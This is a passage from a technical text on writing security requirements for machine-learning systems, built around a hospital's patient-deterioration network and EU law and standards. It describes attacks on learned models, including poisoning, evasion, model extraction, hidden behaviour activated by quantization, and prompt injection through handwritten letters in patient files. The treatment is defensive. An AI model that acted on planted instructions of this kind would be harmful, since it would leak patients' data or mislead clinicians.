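Some of the ratings also mix accident with attack. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of confusing the network with an unfamiliar object as only medium, because such inputs are rare. Rarity is a good reason in a safety analysis but a weak one in a security analysis, because the attacker in this scenario puts the object on the road deliberately. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the risk levels are their own judgement, not based on incident data or a panel of experts.

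### Failures of a working system

The fourth starting point is a system that already runs. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, present REAL, a framework in which engineers use failures to correct their requirements. It builds on the relation W, S ⊢ R. A failure is a situation that the assumptions W allow but in which the system, built to S, does not achieve R. The engineers repeat three steps:

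1. Identify failures by running the system in many situations. A grammar defines which situations are possible, for instance which pedestrians, weather and movements can occur together, and a search program looks for combinations that violate a requirement. The engineers discard failures in situations that the system was never meant to handle.
2. Analyse the failures by grouping them and naming the obstacle behind each group, meaning a condition that prevents the goal.
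3. Mitigate them by changing the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements, and then test again.

The demonstration is a simulated car that must brake for pedestrians. Its detection network was comparatively reliable with adults but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, because a child takes up little of the picture. The researchers then tried repairs at each level.

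| Level | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use a larger network | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but each picture took 7.22 milliseconds instead of 5.62, and the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Data | Train further on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100 per cent to none in normal weather |
| Data | Train further on 50 labelled failures | Hardly any change |
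| System | Start braking at 30 per cent confidence and brake fully above 85 per cent | Collisions with children fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirements | State the limits of visibility, the time allowed and the braking guaranteed at each level of confidence | The promise became narrower and more precise |

The system-level change is a new requirement that the car shall slow down when the network is unsure. Bennaceur and colleagues' explanation for the larger network's trouble, its longer processing time, is less convincing. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

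The experiments had few runs. In fog, further training raised successful braking from none to 100 per cent, but the original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the repeat also had five, success in all of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent. No stakeholders took part, and Bennaceur and colleagues did not compare REAL with another process. They describe the study as a demonstration and say that the search covers only the situations somebody has put into the grammar.

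At the hospital, the grammar might combine types of patient, sensor and activity. Suppose a prototype keeps missing deterioration in patients who take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The obstacle is that their heart rate stays low even when they are very ill. The hospital could add such patients to the training data, give the network each patient's list of medicines, or require a nurse to check on these patients daily.

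REAL does not consider attackers, which affects the choice of repairs as well as test cases. One permitted repair is to revise W, for example by stating that the system does not cover extreme fog. This is honest and often sensible for accidents, but an attacker looks for exactly the situations that W excludes. If the hospital declares loosely worn sensors out of scope, a patient who wants to mislead the network can loosen a sensor. For security, the hospital should exclude a situation only if the hospital can detect it or if no attacker in its threat model can cause it.

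The search program could work quite well for security because it already rewards situations that break a requirement. The analyst would hold constant everything the attacker cannot influence and let the program vary the rest.

### What each starting point finds and misses

| Starting point | Finds easily | Tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Ways an asset can fail | Neglected assets, such as validation data; accidents as well as attacks | Attacks that run through several assets; properties missing from a ready-made list |
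| Catalogues | Attacks the analyst has never heard of | Attacks nobody has published; harm peculiar to one system |
| Hazards | Failures that hurt people, and whether anyone could step in | Theft, loss of privacy and attacks that only prepare the way for others |
| Observed failures | Weaknesses nobody predicted; false assumptions about the world | Deliberate attacks; anything that leaves the predictions correct |

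These methods reveal different problems. When the contractor copies a week's prediction log, nobody is hurt and every prediction is right, so neither a hazard analysis nor a prototype would reveal the problem. An attack catalogue would point the analyst to model extraction, though perhaps only through queries. An analyst who lists the log as an asset and asks how it must not be used has the best chance of noticing that it must not serve as training data for a copy of the model. A prototype would, however, reveal the problem with patients on beta blockers, because it would repeatedly miss their deteriorations. No attack catalogue mentions these patients, and an analyst who asks how the training data could fail might write "unrepresentative" without thinking of this drug.

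A team can use the first three methods as soon as it has a description of the planned system, but REAL needs a running system. A hospital that wants its requirements before design can still get part of REAL's benefit by training a rough network on old records or by reviewing the patient deteriorations that its existing alarms missed.

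## Requirements already set by law and standards

Laws and standards impose some requirements before a team begins its own analysis. If the hospital is in the European Union, the most direct source is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, or if it belongs to certain regulated products under Annex I. The hospital's network would be high-risk under Annex I if it counted as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

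### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they perform. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples or model evasion;
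- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The general duty of resilience also covers classical attacks, but every item on the list concerns learned behaviour. For each item, the measures have to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. Five items and five verbs make 25 combinations, and a team can easily overlook most of them. Even the short summary on the European Commission's explanatory page, *Article 15*, mentions only measures to prevent attacks. The table applies all five verbs to a labeller who enters false labels, using placeholder numbers.

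| Verb | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Prevent | A labeller's account shall not be able to change labels on histories assigned to someone else |
| Detect | If a labeller mislabels 100 of 2,000 histories, the data team shall receive a warning within a week |
| Respond | Within an hour of a confirmed warning, the registry shall stop releasing models trained on that labeller's work |
| Resolve | The data team shall be able to remove one labeller's work and retrain the model within five days |
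| Control | A prediction of "stable" shall never cancel the alarm for a heart rate that stays above 130 |

The hospital already had the first and last of these requirements. The other three are new because, when it analyzed poisoning itself, it focused on what the model must withstand.

The attacker model in Article 15(5) is narrower than the hospital's. A labeller is authorised to set labels, and the patient who walks about before a measurement is using a registered sensor as its owner. A regulator might still decide that neither is authorised to manipulate the model, but the wording is ambiguous. The hospital should therefore keep its requirements about these two people whether or not the law requires them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the act's provisions on robustness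 and cybersecurity, which they say earlier work had largely neglected.

### When it applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the text of Article 15 unchanged but postponed its application, partly because the standards meant to help providers comply were late.

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
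| Part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Either kind, if the same type and model was on the market before its date | Only after a significant change in design |
| A system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

If the hospital finished its system in 2027, it might not have to comply straight away. Ignoring Article 15 during design would still be unwise, because a later design change could make the whole article apply to a system that was never built to meet it. The hospital would also need legal advice on whether retraining the network counts as a significant change.

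Medical devices may get partial relief from Articles 9 to 15. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, so that providers do not have to meet overlapping requirements twice. A team that designs a device before then cannot be sure which parts of Article 15 will still apply.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, which include most connected devices and software. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, manufacturers have had to report under it since 11 September 2026, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

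A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Digital Omnibus added this rule to the AI Act to make it more visible. Classical security alone does not appear to be enough to satisfy Article 15 this way, because according to a recital to the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should include "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks".

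Under another recital, manufacturers should sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". For ordinary software, that usually means fixing the published bugs. Literal compliance is probably impossible for deep neural networks, which are known to be vulnerable to evasion attacks that have no general fix. However, the recitals allow a manufacturer to explain why a requirement does not fit a product and to address the risk in other ways, such as restricting the product to trusted environments or warning its users.

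The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts medical devices, so the hospital could not use this route if its system were a medical device. A company that sold a similar network for monitoring factory machines might be able to use it.

### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, one of Europe's official standards organisations, provides a broader list in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which became a European standard on 8 December 2025. It has 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Under the principles are 72 numbered provisions, each addressed to developers, system operators (who run the system) or data custodians (who control the data), and the hospital has all three roles.

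The provisions mix classical and learning-specific requirements without labelling them. The table sorts eight provisions by whether each would still apply if hand-written code replaced the network.

| Provision | Kind | What a tester would still have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs (5.1.2-6) | Classical | Which permissions each function needs |
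| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4) | Classical | Nothing more |
| Release cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal any change to a file, for model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Classical | Which files count as components |
| Mitigate attacks through an interface offered to outsiders, for example by limiting the rate of access (5.2.2-2) | Both | Which attacks, and what limit |
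| Design the system to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" (5.1.2-2) | Learning-specific | Which attacks, how strong, and how often one may succeed |
| Include data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in threat modelling (5.1.3-1) | Learning-specific | How thorough the analysis must be |
| Document where public training data came from, because somebody may have poisoned it (5.2.4-2) | Learning-specific | Nothing more |
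| Evaluate whether users can reverse engineer the model or its training data from the outputs (5.2.5-4) | Learning-specific | How many queries a user gets, and how close a copy may come |

A tester could check most of the classical provisions almost as written. The learning-specific ones either omit the quantities a test would need or require a document or an activity instead of a property of the system. For example, an auditor who confirms that the hospital has recorded the sources of its data still does not know whether the model tolerates a single false label.

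ETSI uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". Developers are required to analyse threats, but the sentence about poisoning, inversion and membership inference uses "should", as does the provision about reverse engineering. A developer could therefore claim to conform without testing for membership inference. A team that wants those recommendations to be binding has to adopt them as its own requirements.

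Two obligations would be particularly useful to a hospital that bought its network. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so the hospital would learn some of the supplier's trust assumptions. Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. If the hospital will run a quantized version, it should evaluate that version, because quantizing can activate hidden behaviour.

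Some provisions need interpretation. Under one ETSI provision, training data that is not public "shall only be present in the training and development environments". The hospital trains on patients' records, which must also stay in its central database because doctors need them. ETSI presumably means the copy prepared for training, but the hospital should write that interpretation down because another reader might take the provision literally.

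EN 304 223 is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the part of the act it covers. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) lists only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and describes the others as still in development.

### The draft standard for Article 15

One of those drafts, prEN 18282, deals with Article 15(5) itself. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) comes from a joint committee of Europe's two other official standards organisations. They submitted it for public enquiry on 7 May 2026 and forecast publication for 12 January 2027. In November, the project page of the German standards institute, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still listed it as a draft.

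The first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures, agreed in October 2025, for the standards that support the AI Act. If the enquiry goes well and the organisations skip the usual final vote, they will leave reviewers' comments for the next version. A published standard creates the legal presumption only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

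The draft sets out the work in a fixed order. The examples in the last column are not from the draft.

| Step | What it covers | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Operational context, assets and conditions of use | Patients measure themselves at home, unsupervised |
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses specific to AI | Small shifts in the readings can change the prediction |
| Threats | Attacks that could use those weaknesses | A patient shifts the readings to get a bed |
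| Risks | Which threats matter and which risks to accept | The bed may go to someone less ill |
| Measures | Ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks | A nurse repeats suspicious measurements |
| Tests | Resistance to poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks; red-team exercises | A tester who knows the weights searches for shifts that cause a false alarm |
| Acceptance criteria | Which test results are good enough | Shifts of up to 5 per cent cause a false alarm for no more than one stable patient in 100 |

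A last clause requires documentation of the whole process. The clause on tests also covers what the tester assumes the attacker knows.

Identifying vulnerabilities before threats suits learned components better than classical ones. Evasion affects deep neural networks in general, so the hospital can list it before anyone has chosen the number of layers. Most classical vulnerabilities depend on a design that does not exist yet, so this order would not work well for classical security.

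The table is less helpful in placing the acceptance criteria last. A team that follows it from top to bottom will choose its measures before deciding what they have to achieve, and might then be tempted to set the limit at whatever level its favourite defence reaches. In the patient example, the last row contains the security requirement, and the nurse's second measurement is a control. The hospital should therefore set the acceptance criteria as soon as it has assessed the risks.

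The draft defines an "adversarial example" as a typical input with a small change, but "model evasion" as any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A patient who puts the sensor on a healthy relative evades the model without producing an adversarial example in this sense.

### What falls between the documents

The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. This is reasonable because good standards for ordinary systems already exist, but the hospital could therefore satisfy the draft and still let anyone on its network download the weights.

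It can be hard to tell which standard covers an attack. The draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information, including a model's parameters, which seems to include theft of the weights file. But a note adds that such attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", and a thief who copies the file from a backup disk uses none of these in the sense the note appears to intend. An AI assessor could reasonably leave the backup disk to the colleague who handles conventional security, and that colleague might treat the file as an ordinary backup without knowing what a thief could do with it.

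EN 304 223 reduces this problem because it covers both kinds of requirement, but many of its provisions are too general to replace either specialised standard. The hospital will probably need an ordinary security standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, as well as the AI-specific one. Someone then has to coordinate the two by keeping one list of assets and requirements, recording which document each requirement comes from, and checking whether any requirement relies on an assumption that another document was supposed to secure. This list fits naturally into the risk management process that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, since prEN 18282 is designed to feed its results into that process.

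Work outside Europe may eventually help. ISO/IEC 27090 will give international guidance on security threats to AI systems, but prEN 18282 still cited it as a draft in May 2026. In August 2025, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI. An overlay selects controls from NIST's existing catalogue for ordinary information systems and adapts them to one kind of use. One of the proposed uses is predictive AI, which would include the hospital's network. Overlays should leave less of a gap because they start from the classical catalogue and add what AI needs. However, they also start from controls, so a team would have to work out which requirement each control is meant to serve.

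### Fifty requirements for vehicles

Before these documents existed, a group from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and the car supplier ZF tried to fill a similar gap for road vehicles. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues pointed out that the main rules for vehicles did not address AI. These included UNECE R 155, the United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. The group selected and reworded the parts of existing standards that were relevant to neural networks, producing 50 technical requirements. The requirements do not cover privacy, so a manufacturer would have to look elsewhere for limits on membership inference.

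Each requirement comes with a recommendation for each of the four risk levels in ISO 26262. An auditor chooses and justifies the requirement's parameters, describes the test, and gives a pass or fail verdict. The group tried three requirements on a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

| Requirement | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | At least 90 per cent accuracy in simulated heavy rain; the network reached about 79 per cent | Fail |
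| The same | At least 90 per cent accuracy under a calculated evasion attack; it reached about 21 per cent | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | The auditor inspects the documents and code that divided the data | Pass |
| Somebody explains the model's decisions, to compare the model with what its designers intended | Software highlights the part of each picture that influenced the decision most, for 60 pictures of each sign | Pass |

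The trial shows how much depends on the parameters. The group turned "allowed worst-case error" into a test of bad weather in one case and of an attacker in the other, and chose the limit of 90 per cent only as an illustration. The strength of the attack is also debatable. If its budget of 0.3 refers to the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change every pixel by almost a third of its range, which a driver would notice. Alagarswamy and colleagues regard physical attacks, such as stickers on the sign, as the greater threat. The explanation test was probably too easy, because an earlier stage is supposed to crop each picture around its sign, so a network could pass just by looking at the centre.

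The gap in vehicle regulation has only partly closed. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI and safety in road vehicles, but it covers safety more than attacks. The AI Act treats vehicles differently from medical devices, and Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union expects the laws for such products to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Until they do, a car manufacturer can use the 50 requirements as a starting list but has no legal duty to meet them.

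### Whether "appropriate" and "where possible" can be checked

A tester cannot determine with a yes-or-no test whether a system's level of cybersecurity is "appropriate". By the definition used for the hospital, Article 15(5) therefore states security goals and leaves the provider to set the requirements. The article could hardly set them itself, because it applies to medical devices and to software that screens job applicants, and no single number would suit both.

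Other provisions supply only some of the missing detail. Article 15(2), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. It does not name cybersecurity, although "any other relevant performance metrics" might include it. The draft prEN 18282 is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it can hardly set limits for every kind of system and attack. The draft also lets providers use an alternative when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as they justify it in the technical documentation.

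The provider therefore has to choose the number and justify it. The hospital might define an appropriate level of resistance to evasion as the one it has already set, which requires alerts for 90 per cent of deteriorating patients despite shifts of up to 5 per cent. Its documentation would explain why 5 per cent is realistic and what protects the remaining patients. An auditor could then test whether the system meets that level and challenge the explanation, but could do neither if the hospital wrote only that its measures were appropriate.

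ETSI requires developers to provide security updates and patches "where possible". This exception would be lenient for ordinary software, but it is realistic for a learned component. ETSI also requires contingency plans for cases in which developers cannot provide an update, so developers remain responsible even when the exception applies.

The hospital can combine the two provisions into one requirement: within 30 days of confirming a weakness, the developer shall either release a tested fix, or record why none is available and put a named contingency measure into operation. A tester can check that the developer has done one or the other. It is harder to judge whether the recorded reason is true, and the hospital would need a reviewer who knows the current defences and did not build the model.

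## What it would mean to find every requirement before design

The hospital now has requirements from diagrams, asset lists, attack catalogues, hazard analyses and the law, and its managers will want to know whether the list is finished. Threat analysts have no agreed answer. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) lists the lack of a "definition-of-done" as a known problem in the field. Engineers can use the relation W, S ⊢ R to tell when they have done enough to meet R, but only for the R they wrote down. The hospital can prove that signatures protect patients' readings and still have no requirement for the prediction log because nobody thought of it.

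A list of security requirements is absolutely complete if it omits no relevant requirement. It is relatively complete if, for every item on a stated list of assets, properties and threats, the team has written a requirement or recorded why there is none. Nobody can show that a list is absolutely complete, but a team can achieve relative completeness and an auditor can check it.

### Why nobody can show that nothing is missing

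The argument runs as follows:

1. A list is absolutely complete only if no attack, at any time in the system's life, can do serious harm without breaking a requirement on it.
2. Nobody can establish this by observation.
3. It would therefore have to follow from a full account of the possible attacks and of everything worth protecting.
4. Attackers invent new attacks, and teams discover some assets late.
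5. Any account also sorts attacks and assets under headings, and nobody can use a list to show that its own headings leave nothing out.
6. So nobody can show that the list is absolutely complete.

The claim about observation comes from *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016). An attack that did harm without breaking any requirement would prove the hospital's list incomplete, but ten years without such an attack would not prove it complete, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley applies this to goals that a team derives from threat modelling. The team can observe that it has met them, but an attacker who "steps outside" the model can still do harm. Formal proof does not rule out such harm, because every proof assumes limits on what attackers can do.

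Attackers keep inventing new attacks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks on language models from 932 papers and sorted them into 2,521 groups. After a peak in late 2023, about one in five newly reported attacks extended their classification. They call this an apparent rate because the extraction may have missed earlier reports of the same attack.

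A new attack does not always call for a new requirement, though. The hospital already requires that nothing in a patient's file shall cause the system to disclose another patient's data, and this covers injections that nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, "Loading a model shall not execute code from the file" covers every flaw that would allow such execution. Because one requirement can rule out countless vulnerabilities, each vulnerability does not need its own, even if the supply of undiscovered ones is effectively unlimited, as Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*. Spring's argument rests partly on Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour.

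Spring defines a vulnerability as a condition that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", which makes completeness even harder to achieve. People may discover an implicit policy only when somebody violates it, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. In Spring's example, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is behaving correctly if its owner runs a public service, but has a vulnerability if it is meant for one organisation. Assets can also appear over time. The hospital's prediction log began as a maintenance record and became a different kind of asset once somebody realised that a contractor could train a copy of the network on it.

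Iyer and colleagues describe their headings as "collectively exhaustive over the corpus". Every attack in the papers they collected has a place, but an attack that is in none of the papers might not. A team could choose headings that cover every attacker by logic, for example "attackers with an account" and "attackers without one". But writing one requirement under "attackers without an account" does not show that the team has thought of everything such people could do, so the list of requirements under each heading could still be incomplete.

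### A table that a team can finish

Relative completeness needs a procedure that two teams would carry out in much the same way. One that suits the hospital is:

1. List the assets, the properties to preserve, the stages of the system's life and the kinds of access an attacker could have. Date the lists and note where each item came from.
2. Make a cell for every combination of asset, property and stage.
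3. In each cell, go through the kinds of access and ask how someone with that access could harm the property at that stage.
4. Write a requirement, cite an existing one that covers the case, or record a reason for having none.
5. Have somebody who did not fill in the table challenge the reasons.
6. Add any new asset that the requirements create, such as a signing key, and fill in its cells too.

Suppose the hospital lists five assets (patients' readings, training data, weights, predictions and the prediction log), three properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and four stages (data preparation, training, use and retirement). That gives

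5 × 3 × 4 = 60

cells. With four kinds of access (a stranger, a patient, a member of staff and a supplier), the team has 240 questions to answer. At two minutes each this is a day's work, though the difficult ones will take longer. These are the 12 cells for the weights, with placeholder numbers.

| Property | Data preparation | Training | Use | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | None, because no weights exist yet | Only the data team's accounts shall be able to read unfinished weights | Only the registry and the prediction server shall be able to read the weights | Within 30 days of withdrawing a model, the hospital shall erase every copy except one in an archive |
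| Integrity | None, because no weights exist yet | The tuning process shall accept only the model that training produced | The server shall refuse any file that differs from the approved one | The server shall refuse a withdrawn model even if its signature is valid |
| Availability | None, because no weights exist yet | None, because retraining can wait for a few days | Staff shall be able to restore the last approved model within an hour | The archived copy shall stay readable for ten years |

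The hospital already had the three requirements in the "use" column, but the other five are new. The one about withdrawn models matters most, because an old model keeps its valid signature, and an attacker who knows its weaknesses could put it back into service without forging anything. The last column also reveals a conflict, because destroying a withdrawn model completely would best protect confidentiality, but investigators may need the model to reproduce an old prediction. The team therefore settled on a single archived copy.

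Some cells need several entries once the team considers who has access to what. For the confidentiality of the weights during use, a stranger would have to steal the file, which the rule about reading it should prevent. But a doctor sees predictions and a support contractor sees the log, so this cell also needs the limit on model extraction. Patients see no predictions, so the team has good reason not to add a requirement covering them until the hospital decides to show predictions in the phone app.

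The reasons behind requirements deserve as much care as the requirements themselves. Herley points out that security advice tends only to accumulate, because no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary. For example, Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this does not refute the advice to use a longer one. If the team records a reason, it can later check it and, if necessary, reverse it. If the recorded reason is that retraining can wait for a few days, the team can check whether that is true of the hospital.

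Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, filled in a table of this sort for a system that detects pedestrians. They crossed 16 elements of a data flow diagram with the six STRIDE categories and rated the likelihood and impact of a threat in all 96 cells. These ratings are less useful than reasons would be. For example, they rate spoofing as unlikely for every data store, but a reader cannot tell from the letter "L" what would make it more likely. Listing their assets did lead them to include the algorithm that links pictures to words, which they say the team might otherwise have overlooked.

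A table can also expose gaps in work that many people share. Iyer and colleagues tabulated four attack targets against six techniques and found that the three main public test suites for language models covered at most six of the 24 cells. None of the suites tested attacks that disrupt a service, although researchers have published one that makes a model's output 46 times as long.

But an empty cell is weak evidence that no threat exists. Iyer and colleagues' classification contains no attack that steals information through instructions planted in a document, yet two of the suites test for this, so a team that read the empty cell as "no known threat" would have been wrong. Whoever filed those attacks presumably put them under another target.

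Some threats don't fit in any cell of the table. Suppose the phone app sends an encrypted message every five minutes while the patient is at home. A burglar who can observe the traffic learns when the patient goes out. The readings and the other four assets stay secret, correct and available, so the hospital could fill in all 60 cells properly and never consider the burglar. If somebody adds "knowledge of when a patient is at home" to the list of assets, the table will lead the team to the threat, but nothing in the table prompts anyone to add it.

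### Estimating how much is still missing

A team can get some idea of how many threats it has missed by having two analysts search separately and comparing their results. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many animals in a second catch carry marks. If analyst A finds 12 threats and analyst B finds 10, with eight in common, they have found 14 different threats, and the estimated total is 15.

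| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 8 | 4 |
| A missed it | 2 | Unknown |

B found eight of A's 12 threats, or two-thirds. If B finds two-thirds of all threats, then B's ten are two-thirds of 15:

N = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the analysts found 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 threats, so about one is missing. Multiplying the number that only the first analyst found by the number that only the second found, then dividing by the number both found, gives the same answer, (4 × 2) / 8 = 1. Douglas Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of (13 × 11) / 9 − 1, or about 14.9. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found that, in simulated code inspections by two people, Chapman's version was the best guide to whether a document needed a second inspection.

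Researchers at Bell Labs first used the method on requirements and design reviews in the early 1990s, but nobody knew how many defects those documents contained. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, then tried it on requirements documents with known defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. One document, for a cash machine, had 29 defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and attributed them to assumptions that software development does not fully satisfy.

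The assumption that matters most for the hospital is that the analysts miss things independently. In general, the number that both miss is

α × (4 × 2) / 8

where α, the odds ratio, equals 1 if B is no more likely to find a threat that A found than one that A missed. Suppose there are five further threats that only somebody who knows about attacks on learning would recognise, and neither analyst does. Then six threats are missing, not one, the true total is 20, and α is 6. The analysts' results would still be 8, 4 and 2, so the hospital could not tell the two situations apart.

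*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture–recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs, and shows that the estimate can be wrong without any obvious sign. In one simulation, two logs lost slightly more of the actions that the third could not record. The 95 per cent interval then contained the true number in only 18.7 per cent of trials, though it was hardly wider than before. Theodoro also cites a 2026 project that applies the method to security audits by language models. If a hospital used two runs of the same model as its two analysts, both runs would probably miss mostly the same requirements.

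Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the analysts describe the same threat in different words and don't notice, they will count too few matches. With six matches instead of eight, the estimate rises from 15 to 20. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), because a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. Iyer and colleagues found one attack under 29 names, so matching threats can be harder than it sounds.

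Analysts from different fields cause the same error. Suppose a security engineer finds 12 threats and a data scientist finds ten, with only two in common. The formula gives a total of 60, mostly because each looked where the other did not. A mixed team is useful to the hospital because it finds more threats, but the hospital should not put the team's results into one formula. It could instead employ two people from each field, and compare the engineers with each other on classical threats and the data scientists with each other on learning-specific ones. Briand and colleagues report a simulation in which grouping similar defects improved the estimates. The results would still be rough with only two people in each group.

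Another technique is to plant known faults and count how many the testers find, which the programmer Harlan Mills proposed for software testing. The hospital could pick ten attacks from a catalogue that apply to its system, keep the catalogue from the analysts, and see how many of the ten they list. If they list seven, they have probably missed at least three in ten of the other attacks that apply. The share could be higher because published attacks are better known than most. Critics of Mills's method similarly objected that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones.

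These estimates are better evidence that a search should continue than that it can stop. If the analysts' lists barely overlap even within one field, the hospital has good reason to look further. If the lists agree almost completely, the analysts may have found nearly everything, or they may have had the same training and missed the same requirements.

### What a team can settle before design

Even a relatively complete table may contain entries that nobody can fill in properly until the network exists.

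| Matter | What the hospital can settle before design | What it learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may read patients' records or release a model | Which programs need which permissions |
| Provenance | That every label and data set shall have a recorded source | Which sources are unreliable |
| Attackers | Who would gain from a false prediction, and what they can reach | New attackers, if the hospital shares or sells the network |
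| Robustness | How much tampering the alerts must withstand | How much of it the network can withstand by itself |
| Pre-trained model | What a supplier must disclose, and which tests the model must pass | What the model learned from data that nobody disclosed |
| Abilities | That somebody shall test each new version for new abilities | What those abilities are |

Robustness is the most contentious of these. The hospital can choose both figures in its requirement about tampered readings before anyone designs a network, because the 5 per cent limit on shifts depends on what bodies and sensors can do, and the 90 per cent alert rate depends on how much harm a missed deterioration causes. But it cannot know at that stage whether any network will reach 90 per cent. Alenezi cites interviews in which practitioners said that analysts of learned systems need to consider what performance is achievable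 before anyone makes commitments. Alenezi also includes trial experiments in the planning stage.

Suppose a rough network, trained on old records, reaches 70 per cent. The patients' need has not changed, so the hospital should keep the requirement on the whole system and get the remaining alerts some other way, perhaps from nurses who repeat suspicious measurements. In the notation W, S ⊢ R, the requirement R stays the same and the specification S of each component changes. If no combination the hospital can afford reaches 90 per cent, the managers have to decide openly whether to accept less or abandon the project.

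In the table, all three entries under "data preparation" are based on the assumption that no weights exist yet. That assumption fails if the hospital starts from a supplier's pre-trained network, because weights then exist before the hospital has prepared any data. The team can require the supplier to list its data sources, but the supplier may not know everything they contained.

A model's new abilities can create threats without any change in the hospital's own code. Suppose the language model that summarises patients' files cannot read scanned handwriting, and the analysts record this as their reason for not treating handwritten instructions as a threat. A year later the supplier releases a version that reads handwriting well. Anyone who can get a handwritten letter into a patient's file can now use it to give the model instructions.

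### The case for early requirements

SecMLOps, the framework of Zhang and colleagues, adds security work to every stage of building and running a machine-learning system. In the first stage, planning, the team identifies assets, analyses threats, and sets security goals, requirements and controls. The architect chooses the model and the data sources only in the next stage.

Their own example did not quite put requirements before design. The threat analysis used a diagram that already showed the system's processes and a supplier of pre-trained models, so much of the design existed. The team decided to use adversarial training after a data scientist showed that a simple calculated attack worked, and that demonstration required a trained network. This was sensible, and it suggests that even a team committed to early requirements will need some results first.

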